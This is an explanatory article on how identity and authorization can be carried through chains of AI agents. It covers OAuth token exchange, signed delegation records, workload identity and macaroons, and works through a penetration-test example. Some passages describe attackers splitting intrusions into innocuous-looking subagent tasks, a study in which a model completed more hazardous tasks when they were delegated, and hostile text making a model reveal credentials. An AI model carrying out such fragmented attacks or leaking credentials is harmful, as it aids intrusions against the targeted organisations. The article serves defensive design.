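# Carrying identity and authorization through chains of AI agents, and what it could do against AI-run intrusions

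## What is a delegation chain, and what is lost when a task is split?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as write. It calls other software, such as a search engine or a database, reads what comes back and chooses its next step. Agents can also hand work to other agents. A delegation chain is the resulting sequence from the person or organisation that wanted the work done, through one or more agents, to the tool or service that finally acts. Each handover of a task or of authority is called a hop.

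The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. Security engineers often use the word more broadly, and Lampson (2000), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, applied it to any source of a request, including machines and programs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, sort the principals of an agent system into five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agents, the orchestrator, the subagents and the tools. An orchestrator is the program or model that divides a task, and a subagent is a model instance that receives one part of it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an agent has no legal personhood, so a court can hold nobody responsible until someone finds the person or organisation behind it.

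### A test of a web server

Alice manages security at a firm and wants to know whether its public web server has weaknesses. She asks a planning agent, the orchestrator, to test only that server, finish this week, change no data, and stay out of the payroll database behind it. The orchestrator divides the job and asks a subagent to find out which services the server exposes to the internet. The subagent calls a scanning tool run by another company, and the tool sends the traffic to the server. This delegation chain has three hops, with Alice at the root.

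How much information passes between agents depends on the software, and a common design passes very little. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, a subagent normally starts without any of its parent's conversation. It gets its own standing instructions, its tool definitions, usually a file of project notes, and the text that the parent writes for it. It doesn't get the parent's standing instructions or the results of the parent's earlier tool calls. Only the subagent's final message returns to the parent. Developers want this because a subagent can read dozens of files without crowding the parent's working memory, and several subagents can run at once. When a subagent needs the background, developers can use a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far.

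With the ordinary design, the parties to Alice's test have the following in front of them.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Alice | Her request and the final report | The wording of the subtasks, the individual tool calls |
| Planning agent | Alice's request and limits, the plan, each subagent's final message | The subagents' intermediate steps |
| Subagent | An instruction to list the services at one address | Alice's request, the other subtasks, any limit the planner did not copy |
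| Scanning tool | An address, some settings, a credential | The reason for the scan and the agents behind it |
| The server's administrators | Traffic from an unfamiliar source | Any sign that this is a test |

The planner could copy Alice's name and limits into the subagent's instruction, but any other planner could write the same text, and the subagent would have no way to check it.

### Identity, permission and the token

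A service that receives a call must establish who is calling (authentication) and, separately, whether that caller may do this particular thing (authorization). Lampson reduced authentication to the question "Who said that?" and authorization to who may perform which operations on an object. He added auditing, which records these decisions so that someone can later work out what happened and why.

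An agent can easily have a verified identity without having permission for what it requests. The scanning company can be quite certain that a call comes from a paying customer's software and still not know whether anyone permitted a scan of that server. Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure from the agent's side, where an agent may hold a valid token but lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

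A token is a digital credential that sets out who may do what. (AI companies bill by a different kind of token, a unit of text.) Anyone who has let an app read their online calendar has used one. The user logs in at the calendar company and approves the app. The company's authorization server, the service that checks such requests, then issues a token, which the app presents instead of the user's password. The calendar service, which must decide whether to act on the token, is the relying party. What the token permits is its scope, for example reading events but not deleting them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that delegation to an AI agent can use much the same mechanism, although the agent's autonomy calls for more care over what it may do.

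The relying party also has to know that nobody forged the token or changed it on the way, and a digital signature lets it check this. The issuer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and computes the signature from the private key and the exact contents of the token. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the token has changed. A successful check proves that the holder of the private key signed these contents, but not that the contents are true or that the key belongs to a particular person. In an example in Lampson's paper, an employer certifies that a key belongs to its employee, and a second company can rely on the certificate only because it already knows the employer's key.

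### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can act for Alice in her name alone or in both their names. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one token for another, calls these impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the agent carries a token that identifies only Alice, so a service cannot tell the two apart within the rights the token covers. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both Alice, whose rights are being used, and the agent using them. Impersonation is like lending a colleague your password, while delegation is like sending the colleague with a signed letter.

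Jones and colleagues note that impersonation can be limited in scope or time, and that a token may work only once. But impersonation leaves a less informative record than delegation does. Suppose the test strays into the payroll database. Under impersonation, the log entry lists only Alice, so an investigator cannot tell from it whether she acted by hand, the planner misread her limits, or a thief was using her token. In the last case, the operator, meaning the person or group directing the agents, is not the account's owner. Under delegation, the entry lists both Alice and the planning agent. A thief could still be responsible, but the investigator knows which agent's logs to request next.

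Actual practice is often worse than either. OAuth 2.0, the web's usual framework for the kind of permission in the calendar example, assumes that a user consents and a single application then acts. Otsuka and colleagues argue that firms that apply it unmodified to agents end up replaying the user's token or handing out static keys with broad rights. They cite a 2026 survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A shared key identifies neither Alice nor the agent. They also write that, as of April 2026, no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically which human had authorized an action at the third or fourth hop of a chain.

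The theory for such chains is older than AI agents. Lampson describes every link by one relation, "P speaks for Q about T", which means that Q takes responsibility for whatever P says within a set of statements T. If the planner speaks for Alice about tests of the web server (T₁), and the subagent speaks for the planner about scans (T₂), then the subagent speaks for Alice only about scans of the web server, where the sets overlap (T₁ ∩ T₂). The overlap can never be larger than T₁. Attenuation is the corresponding rule for real systems: each hop may narrow the authority it received but never widen it. Systems do not follow this rule automatically. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation security, points out that a token can list every party in a chain while the permissions stay as broad at the last hop as at the first.

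### Four questions without answers

If the planner doesn't pass on the record of Alice's name, her limits and the purpose, the subagent receives only an instruction to list the services that answer at a certain address. It calls the scanner with a key that the whole firm shares, and the scan works exactly as before. Because the task doesn't need the missing information, software can lose it without anyone noticing.

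The scanning company can name its customer, but if three departments and a contractor use the same key, the customer's name does not identify Alice as the person who asked.

Alice included her purpose in her request to the planner, but the planner did not pass it on. A list of exposed services is as useful to someone looking for a way in as to someone who means to close them, so the next agent can't tell from the task alone what the list is for.

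The limits on a task can be lost when it is split. Alice put the payroll database out of bounds, but the subagent does not have that instruction, and the tool cannot enforce a limit it has not received. If the first scan finds a second machine, a follow-up task to examine it looks like a natural next step.

Splitting a task can also hide what else the same requester is doing. This is the easiest loss to overlook, because it concerns tasks that the subagent and the tool never receive. The planner may have sent ten pieces of work to different subagents and through different companies' tools. If all ten carried a reference to the same root, someone could compare them and might recognise a security test of one server, or a scan followed by login attempts and the copying of a customer database. Without the common root, each company sees only a few unremarkable calls.

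Proposals for what a relying party should be able to check cover some of these questions better than others. South and colleagues want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for specific actions. These checks establish who asked and within what limits. Surapani and colleagues would also establish, at every tool call, which task the call belongs to and which chain it came through. They report a gap in covering the requester's other activity, and they list limits on aggregation, roughly what a series of permitted actions may add up to, among the main unresolved problems. *Bounded Agents* finds the same gap in existing token standards, which do not limit how a delegate combines the operations it may perform.

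### Why each piece looks legitimate

Scanning a server, testing whether a login still works, reading a configuration file and summarising a database table are all routine IT tasks. They become an intrusion when the owner of the systems has not agreed to them, which the individual task does not show. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to recognise the harm from the text it receives, and this is hard when the request has lost its context. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of a set of hazardous tasks when it received them directly, and 61.2% when it was a subordinate that received only what a more permissive planning model passed down.

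Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the matter urgent. It describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations by splitting intrusions into subagent tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing.

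Firms hire people to attack their systems, and a hired tester's traffic can look just like an intruder's. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written by the US standards agency long before AI agents, warns that penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) may appear malicious to the staff who monitor a network. Under the guide, all parties sign a plan that sets out who may test, which systems they may touch, which systems are excluded (the guide's example is a payroll database) and which activities are off limits. The plan also lists the internet addresses the testers will use, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. NIST also suggests giving testers a memorandum of a page or two to show to staff, with the permitted systems and activities and a contact in the security group.

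That memorandum is an early paper version of a delegation record. It has an advantage over a line of text in a subagent's instructions because an employee who doubts it can call the contact. The guide still accounts for the possibility that a real intruder could attack during a test.

AI companies face the same ambiguity in the requests they receive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or a break-in. Under the rules of that programme, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, such dual-use work counts as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorization or goes beyond it. The same technique can therefore be legitimate or abusive depending on the user's intent and authorization, which Alice's subagent and the scanning tool have no means of checking.

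### Stopping an act and answering for it

A record of Alice, her purpose and her limits could support both prevention, which stops an act from happening, and accountability, which means someone has to answer for it. The scanning tool needs Alice's limits, but not her name, to reject an address outside her list. Accountability requires names, so that after a contact with the payroll database, her firm can trace it back to the planner's instruction, and from there to Alice or whoever configured the planner.

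A tool also has less time than an investigator. It has to accept or refuse a call immediately, based on the information that came with it. An investigator can spend weeks collecting logs from several companies, as long as the logs exist and contain something that links one to the next.

Lampson argued that security depends mostly on accountability. In his account, a break-in is worthwhile to a burglar when the value of the loot (V) is greater than the cost of punishment (C) multiplied by the probability of suffering it (p). Locks discourage the casual thief, but perfect locks cost too much and get in everyone's way. Most houses are safe enough because police catch burglars often enough to make burglary unattractive. Lampson concluded that security in the physical world "depends more on police than on locks". A trustworthy record of who asked for what would work mainly by raising p. Lampson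 also said that this reasoning fails in national security, where no police or courts are available to punish the attacker, so a mistake in prevention matters more.

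## How do login standards record that one party acts for another?

The standards behind ordinary web logins can already carry Alice's name part of the way to the scanning tool. Most of them build on OAuth 2.0, the framework behind the calendar example. When Alice starts the planning agent, it sends her browser to her firm's authorization server, where she approves the access the agent requests. The server returns a short code through the browser, and the agent exchanges the code, along with proof of its own identity, for an access token. OAuth also lets a program request a token with no user involved. That works for a nightly backup, but if the planning agent did this for Alice's test, the token would not name her.

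This procedure has no step for the moment when the planner gives part of the job to a subagent.

### Trading one token for another

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, or RFC 8693, fills that gap. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, the IETF, publishes internet standards.) Jones and colleagues wrote it in 2020 for a service that receives a token and must then call another service. They did not have AI agents in mind, but Alice's subagent is in the same position. The planner has called it with a token about Alice, and it now needs a token that the scanning tool will accept. For simplicity, this example assumes that the scanning company trusts tokens from the firm's authorization server. If it trusted only its own server, the two servers would need a further procedure called cross-domain identity chaining.

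The subagent sends the firm's authorization server a request containing two tokens. The subject token represents the party on whose behalf the subagent makes the request, which here is the token about Alice that came from the planner. The actor token represents the subagent itself. The standard makes the actor token optional, but without one the server can issue only an impersonation token. The request can also specify a target service and a scope.

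The server validates each token by the rules for its type and normally authenticates the program that sent the request. A firm may switch this authentication off, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others. Next, the server checks whether the firm's policy allows this subagent to act for Alice, and whether it may do so at the scanning tool. The subject token can help with the first check through an entry called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for the subject.

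If the server accepts the request, it sends the subagent a new token, the token's type and, usually, its lifetime in seconds. It must also include the scope it granted if that differs from the scope requested. If the server rejects the request, it returns an error.

### Reading the token

The contents of the subagent's new token could look like this, with invented names:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.firm.example",
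  "aud": "scanner.example",
  "exp": 1796637900,
  "scope": "scan:web-server",
  "sub": "alice@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-7@firm.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planner@firm.example"
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry is a "claim", the standards' word for one statement in a token. The issuer, `iss`, is the firm's authorization server, and the scanning tool uses that server's public key to check the signature. The audience, `aud`, is the service the token is for, so any other service should reject it. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds from the start of 1970 and here means 10:05 UTC on 7 December 2026. The `scope` is a short text whose meaning the scanning company defines. Here it gives permission to scan one web server.

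The subject, `sub`, is Alice, whose authority the agents are using. The outermost `act` claim, short for "actor", names the subagent, which is using that authority now. The `act` inside it names the previous actor, the planner. In a longer chain, each earlier actor would be nested one level deeper.

The scanning tool now receives Alice's name and the names of both agents, none of which it received when the whole firm shared one key. It still doesn't receive the scan's purpose or a reference number linking the scan to the planner's other subtasks. However, several tokens naming Alice in one week might prompt someone to investigate.

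### What the earlier names are for

Under Section 4.1 of the standard, the scanning tool may base its decision only on the outer claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues write that prior actors in the chain "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions."

Suppose the scanning company learns that an intruder has taken over the planner. It wants to refuse all work that came through the planner, but a tool that follows the standard cannot refuse this token for that reason. Alice is a valid subject, the subagent is a valid current actor, and the scope covers the scan. The nested claims record the planner's name, which supports accountability by letting an investigator find it later but does almost nothing for prevention.

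The rule is practical because the scanning company only has to assess the agent that is calling, not every internal agent at every customer. But the authorization server then has to catch any problem with the earlier agents during the exchange, because nobody further along is supposed to check them.

The standard places few requirements on that server. Jones and colleagues leave it to the server and its configuration whether a token names an actor at all. They suggest using scope and short lifetimes to limit abuse, and mention that a new token might be narrower than the old one, but they don't require it to be. A carelessly configured server could therefore give the subagent wider access than the planner had. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so if Alice cancels the planner's token, the subagent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the firm has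 built a way to pass the cancellation on.

The history also depends on the authorization server alone. When the server signs the token, its signature covers the whole chain, so the subagent cannot delete the planner without detection. But neither agent has signed its own hop, so the scanning tool has no independent evidence that the planner was involved. One response is to use signed chains, in which each hop adds its own proof. Signed chains also address chain splicing, where someone joins pieces of different delegations into one false history.

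Two proposals from 2026 address these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain of actors over several exchanges. One company's server may therefore keep the planner's name while another's drops it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that the existing standards have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, or to mark what kind of entity the actor is. In the token above, only the invented names suggest that `subagent-7` is software.

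### Stolen tokens

Everything so far assumes that the subagent is the one presenting its token. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If somebody copies the subagent's token from a log file, the copy will work until it expires, and the scanning company's records will still show Alice and her two agents. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo name configuration files, markdown files and logs as places where tokens and keys are often left unprotected.

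Proof of possession makes a copied token useless on its own. In the OAuth version, called DPoP, the agent creates a pair of keys and the authorization server ties the token to the public one. With every request, the agent signs a short statement about that request with the private key. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token. Someone who found the token in a log could not produce the signed statement without the private key.

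Fisher and Galluzzo write that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. It can't help when an intruder controls the agent, because the agent will then sign whatever the intruder wants. It also can't help when the intruder started the chain from Alice's stolen account, because every key in that chain is the right one.

### One token for one transaction

A second danger arises inside the scanning company, where one program may take the order, another run the scan and a third write the report. If the first program passes the subagent's token along, the token ends up in more places, and anyone who finds it could use it to order a different scan. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and recommends transaction tokens, which are defined in an IETF draft that had reached its tenth version by July 2026.

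The first program exchanges the access token it received for a transaction token and passes only the transaction token to the others. The issuer adds details of the job to this token, such as the caller's network address, the user's identity and a unique transaction number. For a bank transfer, the issuer would include the amount, and for Alice's scan it could include the web server's address. The token expires quickly, and a thief could not change those details, use the token for another job or present it as an ordinary access token.

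The transaction number comes closest in these standards to the common reference that the planner's ten subtasks lacked. But in this example the scanning company issues the number, which identifies one order inside that company. A second company that received another of the planner's subtasks would create its own number. A service can use a transaction token to get an access token for a call to another company, but the two companies would have to agree to pass a shared number between them.

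### Giving an agent its own name

The `act` claim is only as reliable as the name inside it. If every subagent logs in with the same key, the authorization server can't distinguish `subagent-7` from `subagent-8`, and the chain will list whichever name the software was configured to give. Engineers solved a similar problem for ordinary cloud software, where thousands of programs start and stop with no person present to type a password. They call a running program a workload, and its name and credentials its workload identity.

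The most established system is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://firm.example/subagent-7`, where the first part identifies the organisation that vouches for the name and the second identifies the program. When the program starts, a provisioning service gathers evidence about it, such as which platform launched it and what software it runs. If the evidence meets the firm's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential with a fresh key and replaces it before it expires. The program therefore needs no permanent password that someone could steal.

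The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is generalising this approach. A SPIFFE name is one kind of WIMSE identifier. The group has also drafted a proof of possession for workloads, in which a program signs a short-lived statement for each message. The statement can include a digest (a kind of fingerprint) of a transaction token, which keeps the proof of who is calling tied to the details of the job even when the message passes through intermediate servers.

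Workload identity identifies the program calling the scanning company, but not the person it is working for. A subagent with a valid SPIFFE credential could be working for Alice, for a colleague or for an intruder. OAuth has to identify the person, and the remaining problem is how to combine it with workload identity.

### AIMS

Kasselman and colleagues aim to do this without a new protocol. The six of them work at Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They treat an agent as a workload that uses a language model, and they describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model that a firm could build from several products. Six of its layers are stacked, and policy and compliance apply across all six.

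| Layer | What it does | In Alice's test |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Identifier | Gives each agent one unique name | The subagent's SPIFFE name |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a cryptographic key | A certificate that lasts an hour |
| Provisioning | Issues and renews credentials after checks on the agent and its surroundings | The firm's platform confirms that it launched the subagent |
| Authentication | Lets the agent prove its name to others | The subagent signs its call |
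| Authorization | Settles what the agent may reach | A token for scanning one server |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records decisions and cuts access when risks change | The firm blocks the subagent after it touches the payroll database |
| Policy | Sets the rules for the other layers | Only the security team may order scans |
| Compliance | Compares behaviour with the rules | An auditor checks the logs against the policy |

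Some of the advice goes against common practice. Kasselman and colleagues call permanent API keys, the kind that Alice's firm shares, an "antipattern" because they convey no identity. They would bar the language model itself from accessing the agent's credentials, since hostile text in a web page or document could make the model reveal them. They also say that a tool should exchange the token it receives from an agent for a new one, rather than forward it. A user's click on "approve" in a chat window counts as authorization only after the authorization server has turned it into a verifiable grant.

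The model covers the reason for a task in less detail. Kasselman and colleagues define a "mission" as the objective that an agent receives, usually in ordinary language. They expect a planning step to translate it into access requests, but their document doesn't cover how that step works. If the planner mistranslates Alice's wish to "change no data" into a scope, every other layer will enforce the wrong limit.

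Their access token also names only one agent, in the `client_id` claim, alongside the user in `sub`. That is enough for Alice and her planner, but to record the subagent, a firm would have to add the nested `act` claims from token exchange, which have the weaknesses described above.

AIMS is still a draft, not a standard. The six submitted the July 2026 version, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-03, as individuals. By September, according to the IETF's page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the WIMSE working group had adopted it and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the group can still change any part of it.

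### A credential written for agents

In January 2025, more than a year before AIMS, South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth 2.0 for agents, along with OpenID Connect, a related standard that tells a service who a user is. They want third parties to be able to check the human user, the permission, and whether the actor is an AI. Token exchange handles the first reasonably well and the second partly, but it has no standard way to mark an actor as an AI.

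South and colleagues propose that the user issue a delegation credential. It contains the AI system's unique identity and properties, its permissions and the contexts in which they apply, information about the user, and signatures that let a service check all of this. The credential must link cryptographically to the digital identity of the human who granted it. That identity could be an email account, an employer account or something stronger. The choice matters because people can open an email account under any name.

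The entry for the system's properties is the most unusual part. South and colleagues give the example of a physician who lets an agent log in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens all the records, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the other records and adds a routine caveat that the physician overlooks. The agent had all the permissions it needed, but the credential didn't state that it couldn't process video. With that information, the portal could have requested that a human review the recording.

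They also suggest separate credentials for separate parts of a person's life. An assistant with one credential for work and another for private errands could not use a work document to fill in a personal form, because the service would reject the wrong credential. Alice's firm might also give its planner separate credentials, so that the one for security tests gave no access to anything in the payroll department.

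### NIST's project

In February 2026, NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards apply to software agents, and asked for comments by April (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). Galluzzo (2026) said in a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

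Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those comments for the August post. They complain that early users of agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades. People share their passwords with agents, developers give agents keys that never expire, and firms grant access far beyond what the task needs. Many also run agents inside a user's account on a laptop, where the agent has all of the user's access and its commands look like the user's. NIST thinks an agent should instead have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it, and should hold only short-lived tokens for particular services.

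The post is cautious about asking a human to approve each step. Attackers have long exploited people's impatience by sending login prompts until the victim taps "accept", and an agent that keeps asking for permission trains its user to approve requests in the same way. Alice's approval of the fortieth scan would look valid in the log, but she might have given it without checking the request.

Fisher and Galluzzo see a harder problem outside the workplace. A firm can decide how its own agents identify themselves, but an online shop has little or no control over its customers' agents. If a customer has given an agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Work on credentials that bind a consumer's agent to the consumer is at an early stage.

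The post ended by promising to set out principles for durable agent design next. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026), followed on October 27.

### Are the existing standards enough?

NIST expects protocols for agents to develop from today's identity standards, and many specialists agree. Kalyanasundaram (2026), who works at the identity vendor WSO2, argues for extending these standards rather than building special infrastructure for agents, because the identity community has spent twenty years hardening the standards. Kasselman and colleagues add that separate solutions would duplicate effort and might not work together.

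This position fits the first hop well. A firm can already use OAuth and a SPIFFE name to record in its logs that the planner acted for Alice. If the logs still show a shared key, the cause is almost certainly haste or cost, which a new protocol would not fix.

The case for existing standards is weaker further along the chain. Eleven of the normative references in AIMS, the documents an implementer has to follow, are unfinished drafts, so "existing standards" describes only part of what it combines. The drafts include transaction tokens, the WIMSE credentials and the procedure for crossing between organisations. Prasad and colleagues and McGuinness also want to build on OAuth, but both found that rules a chain of agents needs are missing. The realistic version of the conservative view is therefore that the old standards are a good foundation, but much of what must be built on them is unfinished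 or missing.

In a comment under NIST's August post, a contributor from Hushmesh argues that an agent inherits every weakness of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators, key storage and policy systems. When agents from several organisations work together, each relying party has to trust all of these people and systems in every organisation, and tokens don't record them. The commenter wants a new architecture that makes these dependencies verifiable. This would address a weakness in Alice's token, which only one authorization server vouches for. That server could be careless or compromised without the scanning company noticing. Hushmesh has a commercial interest in the answer, but so do the identity vendors on the other side.

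Another reader of the post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The objection is correct and applies to new protocols as much as old ones.

The proposals have become difficult even to sort, and *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) begins by separating two independent ones that are both called AAuth. One is by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, and now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. Flanagan suggests looking first at the functions an architecture for agents needs, including a record of the agent's mission, proof of identity, evidence about the circumstances and a decision on each action. Of these functions, the established standards handle identity best and the record of the mission worst.

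The vendor SpruceID asked NIST to test part of the dispute through a demonstration comparing OAuth delegation with credentials that themselves carry an agent's permissions. The demonstration would measure both for security, scalability and the work of running them.

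## How can every link be proved and prevented from widening its authority?

The token that the subagent presents to the scanning tool has two weaknesses. Only the firm's authorization server attests to the planner's part in the chain, and nothing requires that server to give the subagent less access than the planner had. Some designers add signatures to OAuth so that each agent leaves its own evidence. Others use capability tokens, which contain their own limits, and any holder can tighten those limits without contacting a server.

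To compare these designs, suppose Alice's web server is three machines, `web-1`, `web-2` and `web-3`. At 10:00 she gives the planner two hours and at most 500 requests to test them. The planner needs to limit the subagent to `web-1`, 30 minutes and 100 requests.

### A signed record for every hop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, list three things that the nested `act` claim lacks. It doesn't record the limits that each hop imposed, it contains no evidence from the delegating agent that it agreed to the hop, and it comes with no procedure for stopping to ask the user. Their June draft, which no IETF working group had adopted at that point, adds a second claim called `delegation_chain`. It is a list with one record per hop, newest first. The record of the planner's handover could look like this:

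```json
{
  "delegator_id": "spiffe://firm.example/planner",
  "delegatee_id": "spiffe://firm.example/subagent-7",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1796637600,
  "scope": "scan:web-1",
  "operation_summary": "List the services on web-1",
  "root_evidence_ref": "approval-0412",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}
```

The planner creates `delegator_signature` with its private key, and the authorization server creates `as_signature` with its own. Each signature covers all the other entries, so neither party can change the scope or the recipient afterwards. The planner can't deny the handover, and an intruder who controls the server can't produce the planner's signature.

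That last protection is incomplete because Liu and colleagues require the server's signature but only recommend the planner's. An intruder who controls the server could leave out the planner's signature, and the scanning company is safe from this only if it rejects records with only one signature.

Alice doesn't sign anything, because her approval comes before the first record. The token refers to her approval through her name in `sub` and through `root_evidence_ref`, which can point to an entry in an audit log. The records can therefore prove that the planner passed the job on, but the scanning company still depends on the authorization server for evidence that Alice approved it.

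The scanning tool checks the signatures and then checks that the chain is continuous, meaning that the agent that received the task in one record is the agent that passed it on in the next. (The formula for this rule in the June draft has its indexes the wrong way round. A program that followed it literally would reject the draft's own two-hop example.)

The server must also refuse any scope wider than the planner's, and the tool must check the scopes again. With plain scopes, this means comparing two lists. A limit of 100 requests doesn't fit in such a list, so the planner would have to write it as a policy, a short program in a rule language such as Rego. Checking whether one program is always at least as strict as another can be very slow or impossible. In that case, Liu and colleagues let the tool rely on the server's signature, so protection against widening once again depends on a single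 server.

The draft lets the server pause the exchange to consult Alice, sending her to a page that shows the subagent's identity, its scope and a summary of the task. Liu and colleagues recommend this when she has never approved the receiving agent before, when the operation is risky, or when the task leaves the firm. This is more selective than the constant prompts that NIST warns against.

Long chains are impractical in this format because each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes. Five hops can take up 5 KB, and many web proxies accept only 8 KB of headers. The recommended maximum is five hops. The server can instead store the chain and put only a reference in the token, but then the tool must fetch the chain before checking it.

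### What the scanning tool gets to see

Prasad and colleagues focus on proving the path a task took and controlling who sees it. In their design, the authorization server creates a random identifier when a job starts, and every token issued for that job carries it. If the planner's ten subtasks belonged to one job, they would have the shared identifier they lacked in Alice's original test. But a planner could instead start a new job for each subtask and get ten unrelated identifiers.

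A firm picks one of six profiles for each job and has to keep it until the job ends. A profile combines a kind of evidence, declared or verified, with a level of disclosure. Under a declared profile, the authorization server alone vouches for the chain, and Prasad and colleagues assume that no agent colludes with it. Under a verified profile, each agent also signs a "step proof" when it passes work on. The subagent's step proof covers:

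- the identifier of the job
- a digest of the chain so far
- the subject, normally Alice
- the agents that the subagent may know about, with itself added at the end
- the target of the next call, here the scanning tool
- the time of signing.

The digests link the proofs together. If pᵢ is the proof from hop i and H is a function that computes a digest, the server updates the state of the chain roughly as follows:

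cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(pᵢ))

The chain starts from a random value c₀. The planner's proof p₁ produces c₁, and the subagent signs c₁ as part of its own proof p₂. If anyone later replaced p₁, the replacement wouldn't produce the c₁ that the subagent signed. An investigator can check this only if someone kept the proofs, because the token contains just the digests. An IETF draft that accompanies McGuinness's actor profile proposes a similar chain, in which each agent signs its own participation and the target it authorized.

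The three levels of disclosure determine which names the scanning tool receives.

| Disclosure | Agents named in the token | What the tool can conclude |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full | Planner and subagent | Which agents handled the task, and in what order |
| Subset | Both, one or neither, as the server chooses | Only that the named agents took part; others may be missing |
| Actor-only | Subagent | Only which agent is calling |

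Under full disclosure, the scanning company may refuse a token because of an earlier actor, such as a planner that an intruder has taken over. It can't do this under plain token exchange or actor-only disclosure. With actor-only disclosure, Prasad and colleagues also forbid recipients to guess at hidden agents from what is missing. They suggest full disclosure for an emergency change to critical infrastructure, subset disclosure for a regulated merger review, and actor-only disclosure for a bank's payment pipeline.

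The step proofs are better at identifying agents than at limiting what they may do, because they have no entry for scope. The server must restrict each token to the target that the agent signed for, or something narrower, but the server's own policy determines what the agent may do there. The planner opens the job with its own login, and local policy also determines how the token describes the subject, so a badly configured server could produce a fully signed chain that begins at the planner and omits Alice.

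### Macaroons

A macaroon, a token format from 2014, builds narrowing into the way the token is computed. It uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a text and returns a short code. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the code, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code.

The issuer chooses a secret key K and an identifier for the token, and computes a first signature:

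sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each restriction rᵢ then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

For Alice's test, the issuer adds three restrictions before it gives the macaroon to the planner:

```
sig0 = HMAC(K,    "test-0412")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "host is web-1, web-2 or web-3")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "before 12:00")
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "at most 500 requests")
```

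The planner receives the identifier, the three restrictions in plain text, and sig₃. It doesn't receive K or the earlier signatures. To narrow the macaroon for the subagent, it continues the calculation:

```
sig4 = HMAC(sig3, "host is web-1")
sig5 = HMAC(sig4, "before 10:30")
sig6 = HMAC(sig5, "at most 100 requests")
```

The subagent gets all six restrictions and sig₆. Whoever holds K can check the macaroon by repeating the calculation from the beginning and comparing the result with sig₆. If they match, the verifier tests each request against all six restrictions.

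Suppose the subagent tries to restore the planner's limit of 500 requests. It can delete the last three restrictions from the text, but it would then need the matching signature, sig₃, which it can't recover from sig₆. It also can't remove only the 30-minute limit, because it doesn't have sig₄, which it would need to compute HMAC(sig₄, "at most 100 requests"). Anyone can add a restriction, so the subagent can add "at most 10,000 requests", but the earlier limit of 100 still applies.

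If A₀ is the set of actions that the issuer permits and Rᵢ is the set that restriction i allows, the authority after n restrictions is:

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Each new term can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged, so Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁. This extends Lampson's overlap between two delegations to any number of hops. The verifier applies every rule, so it avoids the difficult task of determining whether one is stricter than another.

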